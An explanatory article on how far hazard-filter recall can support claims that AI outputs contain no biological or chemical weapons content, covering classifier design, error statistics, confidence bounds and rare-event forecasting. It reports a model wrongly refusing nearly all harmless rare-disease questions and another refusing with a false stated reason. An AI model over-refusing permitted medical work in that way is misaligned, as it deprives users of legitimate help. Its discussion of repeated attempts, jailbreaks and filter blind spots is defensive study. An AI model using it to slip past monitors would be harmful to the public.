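# Can classifier recall show that AI outputs contain no hazardous biological or chemical content?

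## What a hazard filter does and what recall measures

Large language models hold a great deal of knowledge about biology and chemistry, and a small part of it could help someone make a weapon. Developers therefore use hazard filters, which are automated checks that block or flag dangerous content in what users send and what the models return. The usual score for such a filter is its recall, the share of truly hazardous items that it flags. A recall of 96% means that the filter missed 4% of the hazardous items in the test, so even a high recall does not prove that a filtered model's outputs contain no hazardous biological or chemical content. Whether recall can support a weaker but useful claim, such as an upper limit on how much hazardous content gets through, depends on how the filter works, what the testers counted as hazardous and which outputs the claim covers.

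### From request to release

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how laboratories measure the amount of live virus in a sample. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which an input classifier scores the question before the model writes anything. If the score is low enough, the model starts to answer. At every token (the word fragments in which a model writes), an output classifier produces a new score that estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If that score crosses a set limit, the system cuts the answer off.

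The user keeps any text received before the classifier flags an answer, so a flag is not the same as a successful block. During testing by Sharma and colleagues, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Those cases would still have counted as catches in a recall measurement of the classifier alone.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changed the design in two ways. Its classifier scores the answer together with the question, because some answers look harmless when read alone. It also splits the check into two stages to save compute. The first stage uses little compute and screens all traffic, then sends the suspicious part, about a tenth of traffic in one version, to a stronger second stage that uses more. The first stage can be oversensitive because its alarms only send an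 exchange on for further checking. But the second stage never receives what the first stage lets through, so the recall of the whole system cannot exceed the recall of the first stage.

Besides blocking or releasing an answer, a system can steer the model or review the conversation later. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes steering, in which the system adds instructions to the model's prompt when a classifier detects likely misuse. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), slower offline monitors review conversations afterwards. They perform better than the real-time classifiers because nobody is waiting for an answer, but they run too late to stop the answers they examine.

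An outside observer can't easily tell these steps apart. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports 305 refusals on one set of specialist medical questions. Of these, 266 were empty, which is consistent with a block before the model wrote anything. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning that the system had stopped partway.

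### Pattern filters, learned classifiers and refusals

A pattern filter matches fixed items, such as keywords, names on a list of controlled agents or known genetic sequences. Anthropic applies the same principle outside biology when it compares digital fingerprints of uploaded images with a database of known child abuse material. Developers train a learned classifier on examples of harmful and harmless text, and it then scores new text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that automated monitoring, including keyword detection, may block many legitimate scientific questions, and that a trained classifier may misinterpret the rules behind its training. Anthropic's rules are a written list of permitted and restricted content, which a language model uses to generate the training examples.

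As a third safeguard, developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests. This training changes the model's parameters, while a hazard filter runs outside the model and leaves them unchanged.

People often quote refusal rates as if they were a filter's recall, but the two can differ widely. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of safety screening for genetic design, gave models both toxin sequences and benign ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the benign ones. Counting these refusals as hazard calls, rather than excluding them, changed the measured recall about tenfold. Such refusals correlate with hazard, but they don't show that the model screened the sequence at all. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused only once in the same study. It refused a benign sequence, and its stated reason was that the sequence contained invalid characters,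 although the characters were valid.

### The basic measures

In a hypothetical test, experts read 1,000 model outputs and give each one a reference label, which the test treats as the truth. They label 50 outputs hazardous and 950 harmless. The filter flags 48 of the hazardous outputs and wrongly flags 40 of the harmless ones. It releases the remaining 912.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
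|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all outputs that are hazardous | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
| Recall | Share of hazardous outputs that the filter flags | 48 / 50 | 96% |
| Miss rate | Share of hazardous outputs that pass | 2 / 50 | 4% |
| Precision | Share of flagged outputs that are hazardous | 48 / 88 | about 55% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless outputs that the filter flags | 40 / 950 | about 4% |
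| Residual share | Share of released outputs that are hazardous | 2 / 912 | about 0.2% |

Precision depends heavily on prevalence, and hazardous content makes up a far smaller share of real traffic than of a purpose-built test set. If one output in 10,000 were hazardous, the same filter would catch 96 of the 100 hazardous items in a million outputs and raise about 42,000 false alarms. Precision would drop from 55% to about 0.2%, but recall would not change.

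A learned classifier gives each output a score, and the system flags outputs that score above a threshold people choose. If the developer in the example lowers the threshold so that the filter flags 49 of the 50 hazardous outputs and 150 harmless ones, recall rises to 98%, but precision falls to 25% and the false-positive rate rises to 16%. If the developer instead raises the threshold so that the filter flags 42 hazardous outputs and 8 harmless ones, precision is 84% and the false-positive rate is below 1%, but recall falls to 84%. At the lowest possible threshold, the filter blocks everything and recall is 100%. Readers can therefore infer very little about a filter's quality from recall without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

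*RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 19 models on biological research prompts, addresses the same problem for refusals with Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. J is 0.92 in the table's example and zero for a filter that blocks everything. However, J gives equal weight to a percentage point of missed hazards and a percentage point of blocked harmless work, and few people would accept that weighting for weapons content.

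In practice, developers tend to set a limit on false alarms first, and recall is whatever the classifier achieves within that limit. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their main classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chats, and their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. The earlier system of Sharma and colleagues had increased refusals on Claude's traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The limit exists because false alarms do real damage. Okonkwo and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a set modelled on the US medical licensing exam, and 99.4% of the cases in RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis. These were harmless questions, and the two older Claude models in the comparison answered nearly all of them.

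### What counts as hazardous

Recall is the share of truly hazardous items that a classifier flags, so measuring it requires someone to decide which items are hazardous. In biology and chemistry, the same facts can serve both medicine and weapons. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives the example of methods for making vaccines, which can also be used to produce dangerous viruses. Similarly, forecasts of how a pathogen will evolve help people prepare for it but also point to gaps in human immunity.

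*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the same nonprofit, is the most careful public attempt at a definition. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts and sorted them into three sets. Under its scheme, models should refuse the 249 most dangerous prompts from any general user. Another 149 concern dual-use research, and models should refuse these from the public but answer them for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some are close to the boundary, and models should always answer them. Some prompts don't name any agent, so keywords alone are not enough to classify them. Even so, Marshall and colleagues call the threshold of risk "a gradient, not a solid line". A detailed version of the question about measuring live virus would fall into the dual-use set, where the right response depends on who is asking.

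Because of that dependence, the same answers can score differently under different policies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 64.6% for the language model Beam on the 398 prompts that models should refuse when they come from the public, with 62.9% on the most dangerous set and 67.3% on the dual-use set. Under the policy for verified researchers, the dual-use prompts are permitted, so the rate of correct refusals for the same answers becomes 62.9% of 249 prompts, and about 100 refusals that had counted as successes become false alarms.

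OpenAI already runs its models under more than one policy. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI built this model for vetted life-science organisations, trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology, and does not block its answers in real time. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully enable biological weaponization.

Chemistry raises the same difficulty. The rules behind Anthropic's classifiers permit explanations of household chemicals and school chemistry but restrict the acquisition, purification and large-scale production of controlled substances. When the company introduced its real-time classifiers in May 2025, they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also says that its measures do not aim to stop single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of a known nerve agent. An assessor who labels that formula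 hazardous will count a miss where Anthropic counts none, so a published recall figure means little without the definition of hazardous content behind it.

### Four claims of absence

"The outputs contain no hazardous content" can mean at least four things.

The claim may refer to a single output. The filter's release of that output is then evidence for the claim, because released outputs are less likely to be hazardous. In the worked example, an output picked at random has a 5% chance of being hazardous, and a released output has a chance of about 0.2%. The second figure depends on prevalence. If half of all outputs were hazardous, about 4% of the released ones would be too. An expert reading the output will usually settle this claim better than any recall figure.

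The claim may refer to a finished batch, such as the 912 released outputs in the example, where it is false because two of them are hazardous. The expected number of misses is the miss rate multiplied by the number of hazardous items, so a filter with 96% recall would let about 400 through if a larger batch held 10,000 hazardous items. A filter can support an estimate of how many hazardous items remain, but showing that none remain is much harder. Even a filter that caught all 50 hazardous items in the test might have a true miss rate above zero, and only a confidence bound can express how far above zero it might be.

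If the claim covers all future outputs under some stated use, the filter's record counts only if future traffic resembles the test and the system stays the same. SecureBio found that the second condition failed within three months, as refusals of hazardous prompts rose by almost 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell for GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, and barely changed for Claude Opus 4.8. The first condition is even less likely to hold, because some future users will try to defeat the filter. Developers prepare for them with red-teaming, authorised testing in which people or models try to make the safeguards fail. Developers worry most about a universal jailbreak, one reusable approach that defeats the safeguards across many hazardous requests. It could give an attacker substantial uplift, meaning an increase in what a person can achieve with AI help compared with the resources they would otherwise use.

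Developers aim for less than the complete absence of hazardous content. Anthropic states that it does not aim to defend against non-universal jailbreaks. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it is less concerned about one response getting past one layer of safeguards, because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. Both positions are reasonable as security policy, and both accept that some hazardous outputs will get through.

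Finally, the claim may be that the model is unable to produce hazardous content at all. No filter can support this claim, whatever its recall, because filtering does not change the model's abilities. Evaluators who want to measure those abilities remove the filter first. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the testers worked with OpenAI's biological content filters disabled. OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of Astra, without the usual refusal training, for some of its tests. Outside testing, Anthropic gives certain users access to models whose output its classifiers do not restrict, and the classifiers' recall offers no assurance about those outputs.

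## What statistics allows from a measured recall

### Expected misses and the chance of none

To turn a recall figure into a forecast of missed content, a developer needs two more numbers: how many outputs the system produces and what share of them are hazardous. With N for the number of outputs,

expected misses = N × prevalence × (1 − recall).

Suppose a system produces 10 million outputs, 100 of them hazardous (a prevalence of one in 100,000), and its filter has a recall of 0.96. The filter's miss rate is then 0.04, so the expected number of misses is 10,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.04 = 4.

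An absence claim, the claim that a stated set of outputs contains no hazardous content, is true only if the filter missed no hazardous outputs. If there were 100 hazardous outputs and the filter catches each with probability 0.96, independently of the others, the chance that it caught them all is 0.96^100, or about 1.7%, so the developer should be almost certain that it missed at least one. For a 95% chance of no misses, recall^100 would have to equal 0.95, which requires a recall of about 0.9995. With 1,000 hazardous outputs, the required recall rises to about 0.99995. A filter with the same recall can therefore become inadequate as more people use the system.

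Whether misses are independent affects the chance of having none, but not the expected number. Suppose all 100 hazardous outputs answer variants of one question, and the filter either misses them all, with a 4% chance, or catches them all. The expected number of misses is still 4, but the chance of none is now 96%. Clustering makes it more likely that nothing gets through, but when the filter does fail, many more outputs get through. Real traffic probably falls between full independence and this extreme, since someone who wants dangerous help will tend to ask more than once.

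The same filter looks far better if the question is about one released output picked at random. Assume a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The filter then wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless outputs and releases about 9.99 million, of which 4 are hazardous, so the chance that a random released output is hazardous is about one in 2.5 million. In general,

residual share = prevalence × (1 − recall) / [prevalence × (1 − recall) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false-positive rate)].

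That figure is tiny mostly because prevalence is low. With no filter, the chance would be one in 100,000, and a poor filter, with a recall of 50%, would lower it to one in 200,000. A developer who reports that more than 99.9999% of released outputs are harmless therefore tells the public very little about the filter.

### How precisely a test can measure recall

The recall of 0.96, treated as exact so far, is in practice estimated from a test, such as the earlier example in which a filter flagged 48 of 50 hazardous outputs. The exact binomial method, also called Clopper–Pearson, gives the range of true miss rates reasonably compatible with 2 misses in 50, which is 0.5% to 13.7% at 95% confidence. For the 100 hazardous outputs in the larger example, that means about 0.5 to 14 expected misses.

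Many evaluations use a simpler interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. For 2 misses in 50, it gives a miss rate between −1.4% and 9.4%, though a miss rate can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out a worse defect, which is that when a test finds no failures, the interval shrinks to zero width, as if the result were certain. In simulations of thousands of small benchmarks with known true scores, the paper found that nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true score 92.5% of the time when the benchmark had 100 questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval (a better approximation) or a Bayesian one, and consider the exact interval too wide. For a safety claim, an interval that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow, because a narrow one can understate how high the miss rate might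 be.

A test with no misses only puts an upper limit on the miss rate. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses among n independent hazardous items is (1 − m)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for m gives the exact 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Once n exceeds 30, this limit is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used it to warn surgeons about published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had suffered a catastrophic injury to a blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

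If a filter catches all 50 hazardous items in a test, the exact upper limit on its miss rate is 5.8%. A perfect score on 249 items, the number of prompts in BioTIER's most dangerous group, would lower the limit to 1.2%. To support the recall of 0.9995 that the absence claim required, a filter would have to catch about 6,000 hazardous items without a miss, or all but one of about 9,500.

These limits also hold only if the test items are independent and represent the real hazards, and test sets often contain many variants of a few topics. A standard adjustment divides n by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of variants per topic and ρ is the correlation between results on the same topic. With 30 topics, 10 variants each and a correlation of 0.5, 300 items carry about as much information as 55 independent ones, so the limit after a perfect score is about 5.5% instead of 1%. After a perfect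 score, there are also no misses to check for clustering, so the tester cannot estimate ρ and has to assume a value.

The 95% means that if the true miss rate were above the limit, a test of this size would produce at least one miss at least 95% of the time. It is easy to misread this as a 95% probability that the miss rate is below the limit. Calculating that probability requires a prior, a statement of what the assessor believed before the test. With few data, the choice of prior matters, even between priors meant to be neutral. After 50 catches and no misses, the uniform prior that Bowyer and colleagues use gives an average miss rate of 1.9%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 1.0%.

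*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can lead to poor decisions later. Suppose filter A has no misses in 50 items and filter B has 40 misses in 1,000. The upper limits on their miss rates are 5.8% and about 5.2%, so a developer comparing these limits will choose B, although A is probably the better filter. An upper limit is the right number for a promise about the worst case, but a poor one for choosing between systems when one has been tested much more than the other.

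### Failure-free testing and very low failure rates

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what an assessor may conclude when a program has run for some time without failing. Under their Bayesian approach, an assessor with no prior knowledge who sees t₀ hours without a failure should put the chance of surviving another t hours at t₀ / (t₀ + t). A thousand hours without a failure therefore give an even chance of a thousand more. The usual target for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To establish an even chance of surviving a billion hours by testing alone, an assessor would need to see a billion hours without a failure, which is more than 100,000 years.

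The same formula works for outputs. If testers examine 10,000 representative released outputs and find nothing hazardous, the chance that the next 10 million are also clean is 10,000 / 10,010,000, or about 0.1%. A 95% chance would require 190 million clean outputs first. An assessor could start from a stronger belief in the filter, but that belief would need evidence of its own. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but tests for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

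Repairing each failure as it appears improves reliability less and less, because testing tends to find the common faults first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly twelve times as much running time raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce new faults, so an assessor cannot assume that the old version's clean record applies to the new one. Developers who retrain a hazard filter after each miss they discover face both problems.

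*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the drafters of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommend statistical testing at the most demanding safety level but recognise that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

A missed output is not equivalent to a plane crash, and developers don't need failure rates of one in a billion. The argument therefore defeats the absence claim but not the more modest exposure bound, which is an upper limit, with stated confidence and assumptions, on how much hazardous content gets through. Even an exposure bound must account for doubt about whether it holds. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that claims about reliability are rarely certain and that assessors should treat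 their confidence in them formally. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that a filter's miss rate is at most 6%. In the worst case, the miss rate is exactly 6% if the assessor is right and 100% if the assessor is wrong. The expected miss rate is then 0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 100%, or 10.7%, and nearly half of it comes from the 5% chance that the assessor is wrong.

### Why flagged outputs alone cannot reveal recall

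Once a system is in use, reviewers usually read what the filter flags. In the example of 10 million outputs, they would read about 10,100 flagged outputs and find 96 hazardous ones. From these counts they can calculate precision, about 1%, but not recall, which is 96 / (96 + misses). They would have the same data whether the filter missed 4 hazardous outputs (96% recall), 96 (50%) or about 9,500 (1%).

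Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination than those who test negative. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through a hypothetical cancer scan of 500 people. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But if the same proportions hold for those without biopsies, there are about 67 cancers among the people with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, and recall is 57%.

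This correction, which *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* attributes to Begg and Greenes, uses the examined cases to estimate what the unexamined ones contain. It works only if the test result alone determined which cases people examined. The corrected recall is also unstable when the examination finds few misses. In the cancer example, 2 missed cancers among the 40 biopsies would give a recall of 77%, 1 would give 87% and none would give 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100%, which one missed case would have reduced to 70%.

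A filter developer can apply the same remedy by having experts read a random sample of released outputs. For hazards as rare as those in the example, the sample has to be enormous. If experts read 3,000 of roughly 10 million released outputs and find nothing hazardous, the rule of three puts the hazardous share below 0.1%, which still allows about 10,000 hazardous outputs. Since the filter caught only 96, its recall could be as low as about 1%. If the experts found one hazardous output in the sample, the estimated number released would be about 3,300, and the estimated recall would fall from 100% to about 3%. The table shows how many outputs experts would have to read, without finding anything hazardous, to reach better limits. It accounts for large samples covering a substantial share of the 10 million outputs.

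| Hidden hazardous outputs ruled out at 95% confidence | Outputs to read, all harmless |
|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | about 3,000 |
| 1,000 or more | about 30,000 |
| 100 or more | about 295,000 |
| 10 or more | about 2.6 million |
| 1 or more | 9.5 million |

The claim in the last row, that hazardous content is absent, requires experts to read 95% of all outputs. *Missing data as data* makes the same point about crime reports, where a count of zero never proves that there were no burglaries but is much stronger evidence when nearly the whole population has answered.

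The figures in the table also hold only if the experts recognise every hazardous output they read. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers who find a report of no adverse events to ask how thorough the detection was, as well as how many patients took part. If experts recognise 80% of the hazardous outputs they read, their reading 3,000 outputs is equivalent to experts who miss nothing reading 2,400, and the limit rises from 10,000 hidden outputs to 12,500.

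Developers can make better use of their experts by sampling more heavily from the outputs most likely to be misses, which are those that a learned classifier scored just below its threshold. Suppose experts read 20,000 of the 100,000 released outputs with the highest scores, and 10,000 of the other 9.9 million. Each hazardous output they find in the high-scoring group then counts as 5, because they read one in five, and each one from the rest counts as 990. This weighting keeps the estimate unbiased, and the estimate is precise if most misses do lie near the threshold. Sampling this way does very little to lower the upper limit, however. If experts find nothing hazardous among the 10,000 low-scoring outputs, there could still be almost 3,000 hazardous outputs in the group of 9.9 million, and those would be the classifier's worst errors.

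### Errors in the labels

Because experts cannot read hundreds of thousands of outputs, developers often use a language model to judge which ones are hazardous. The judge's mistakes can push measured recall in either direction. If it labels harmless outputs hazardous, the ones the filter correctly released count as misses, and recall looks too low. Recall looks too high when the judge misses the same hazardous outputs as the filter. Suppose a filter catches 80 of 100 hazardous outputs, and the judge recognises all of those 80 but only 5 of the 20 that the filter missed. Measured recall is 80 out of 85, or 94%, while true recall is 80%.

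The standard correction for a judge's errors is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. The share of outputs that the judge calls hazardous consists of true hazards that it recognises and harmless outputs that it gets wrong:

judged share = judge's recall × prevalence + judge's false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence).

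Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (judged share − judge's false-positive rate) / (judge's recall − judge's false-positive rate).

If a judge with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 4% flags 5% of outputs as hazardous, the corrected prevalence is (0.05 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04), or about 1.2%. The denominator is Youden's J, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small.

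When hazards are rare, the numerator of the correction is the bigger problem. Suppose a judge with 96% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate labels all 10 million outputs before any filtering, and 100 of them are hazardous. It will label about 10,100 as hazardous, and the correction will recover the true figure of 100 if the developer knows both error rates exactly. If the developer believes the false-positive rate is 0.09%, the corrected estimate is about 1,140 hazardous outputs. At 0.11%, it is about minus 940.

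To measure the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points at 95% confidence, the developer would need expert labels on about 380,000 harmless outputs. The corrected count of hazardous outputs could still be off by roughly 1,000 in either direction. A margin ten times narrower would take about 38 million labels and leave an error of roughly 100, which is as large as the true count.

Published uses of the correction run into this limit even with much more common events. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the judge's false-positive rate was 3.2%, and the researchers set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the judged share fell below that, so a zero does not show that the event was absent. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the error rates was based on only 3 labels, and three of the four corrected figures for that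 dataset were negative. Low recall causes a different failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check with a recall of roughly 20% that flagged nothing in one set of conversations, so there was no signal to correct.

The correction also works only if the judge's error rates are the same on real traffic as on the labelled sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to build a confidence interval around the corrected figure, but the interval covers chance variation in the samples, not a change in the kind of text the judge is given.

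### Estimating misses from two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture–recapture, can also estimate the number of hazardous outputs using two detectors, such as a learned classifier and a separate team of reviewers. If the detectors find *a* and *b* hazardous outputs, and *c* appear in both lists, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *c*.

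Suppose the classifier finds 80 hazardous outputs, the reviewers find 50, and 40 are on both lists. The classifier caught 40 of the reviewers' 50, so its estimated recall is 80%. The estimated total is 80 × 50 / 40, or 100. Together they found 90, which leaves an estimated 10 that both missed.

Capture–recapture is attractive because nobody has to read millions of harmless outputs, but it depends on the detectors being independent. Suppose there are 200 hazardous outputs, 100 in plain language and 100 in a form that neither detector recognises. The detectors could produce the same counts from the plain-language half alone, so the estimated total would still be 100. The classifier's true recall would be 40%, not the estimated 80%. When detectors tend to find the same easy cases, the estimated total is too low and the estimated recall too high. A third detector lets statisticians model some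 of the dependence, but no number of detectors can reveal a kind of output that all of them miss. For hazard filters, the result is best treated as a minimum estimate of what got through.

### Combining filters

Developers often use several filters, and the combined recall depends on how they connect them. Suppose two independent filters each have a recall of 96%. If the system blocks an output only when both flag it, the recalls multiply, and the combined recall is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%. If either filter can block alone, the miss rates multiply instead, so the system misses 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%, and the combined recall is 99.84%. Letting either filter block also causes more false alarms. If each filter has a false-positive rate of 1%, the system blocks about 2% of harmless outputs when either can block, and 0.01% when both must agree.

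In the example with 100 hazardous outputs, the expected number of misses is about 8 when both filters must agree to block and 0.16 when either can block. The second figure would come close to supporting a claim of absence, but only if the filters' misses are independent. Without that assumption, recall when either filter can block could be anywhere from 96% to 100%. It is 96% if both filters miss exactly the same outputs, because the second filter then catches nothing extra. When both must agree, recall could be anywhere from 92% to 96%, and it is highest when the filters miss the same outputs.

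Littlewood and Strigini explain why even systems built by separate teams are unlikely to fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so one system's failure is a sign that the input is hard and that the other system is more likely to fail on it too. In software experiments, independently written versions did improve reliability, but by much less than they would have if their failures had been independent.

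Multiplying two filters' miss rates can understate the share of hazardous outputs that both miss, because the same outputs may be hard for both. Suppose 90% of hazardous outputs are easy and both filters always catch them, while each filter misses 40% of the remaining 10%. Each filter then misses 4% overall, and multiplying those rates gives 0.16%. Even if the filters fail independently on the hard outputs, the share that both miss is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 1.6%, which is ten times higher.

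The combined miss rate of two filters is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the second filter's miss rate on the outputs that the first one missed. Measuring the second rate takes many hazardous items, because a first filter with 96% recall misses only 2 out of 50. Collecting 50 missed outputs would take about 1,250 hazardous items.

### Repeated attempts

If one attempt gets hazardous content past the safeguards with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

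1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 4% chance of getting hazardous content past the classifier, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34% after 10 attempts, 50% after 17 and 87% after 50. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 1,000 attempts.

The formula requires p to be the same on every attempt, and an average miss rate doesn't guarantee that. A filter with a 4% miss rate might miss any request 4% of the time, or it might always miss 4% of requests and always catch the rest. Someone who repeats one request 100 times has a 98% chance of getting through at least once in the first case and a 4% chance in the second. Changing the request between attempts can raise the chance above either figure.

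Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how repeated sampling affects whether a model gives a harmful response. They put 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

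A model judge labelled which responses were harmful, and its errors also accumulate over 10,000 samples. If it wrongly labelled one response in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would register a hit even if no response was harmful. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests the judge was much more accurate than that, at least on that model's answers.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

The most direct way to estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs is to sample realistic traffic and count the cases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the rate of unwanted behaviour in those replies to forecast the rate after release. Across 20 categories, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual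 rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, with a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 and an actual rate of 35.2.

Williams and colleagues set out to detect new kinds of misbehaviour at rates as low as about 0.003%, or one conversation in 33,000. The hazardous outputs in the running example are three times rarer. Williams and colleagues also note that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, because the chance of seeing it even once is about 10%.

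Red-teaming finds rare failures faster, but it doesn't give their probability, because testers pick inputs that are likely to cause failure. Importance sampling is one of two established ways to search for rare events and still recover a probability. Angell and colleagues used it by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then weighting each response by how likely the original model was to write it. Their results matched those of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

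The other approach breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If one prompt in 10 reaches a moderate level of some behaviour, one in 10 of those reaches a high level, and one in 10 of those reaches an extreme level, then one prompt in 1,000 reaches the extreme level. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. The researchers drew their prompts from an artificial distribution, and they caution that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The method also needs a graded measure of severity, which is easy to define for length but much harder for biological hazard.

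Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, went further and extrapolated beyond anything in their test. They began with the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

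Most of this risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a small test is unlikely to include the worst ones. Jones and colleagues therefore converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and looked at how quickly queries become scarcer as the score rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods, suggests that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a test and extended it to estimate the score of the worst query in a much larger deployment.

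The forecasting method was tested on requests about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. Results from 100 to 1,000 queries were used to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The simpler method also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten scores. For the chance of at least one bad output in up to 500,000 queries, forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

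Errors of this size rule out a precise exposure bound, but a developer can still use the forecasts as a warning that a model with no harmful outputs in 1,000 test queries will produce some in 100,000. Applying the forecasts to a hazard filter has two further limits. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text or keyword, so they missed other ways of conveying the same information. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, and their simulated users did not adapt to the model's refusals.

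## Theoretical limits on detecting hazard from text

Statistical bounds on how often a filter misses hazardous text hold only for traffic that resembles the test data. Computer scientists have also given three reasons to think that no filter could catch every hazardous text, including kinds nobody has thought to test: no algorithm can fully compute what a text means, a filter usually has less computing power than the model it guards, and people can learn something dangerous by combining acceptable answers. None of these arguments can be used to estimate how often a real filter fails.

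### Meaning that no algorithm can compute

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) treats a filter as a function that returns a text unchanged if it belongs to a set P of permissible texts, and otherwise returns something permissible, such as a refusal. A developer can define P by form, for example as all texts that lack certain words, or by meaning, for example as all texts that don't explain how to commit a crime. A pattern filter can check a rule about form exactly, but rules about weapons mostly concern meaning.

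The paper's first result is about texts that describe computer programs. It relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns what programs do rather than how their code looks. The theorem states that if some programs have a behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that behaviour. A developer therefore cannot have a filter that blocks all malware and releases every other program.

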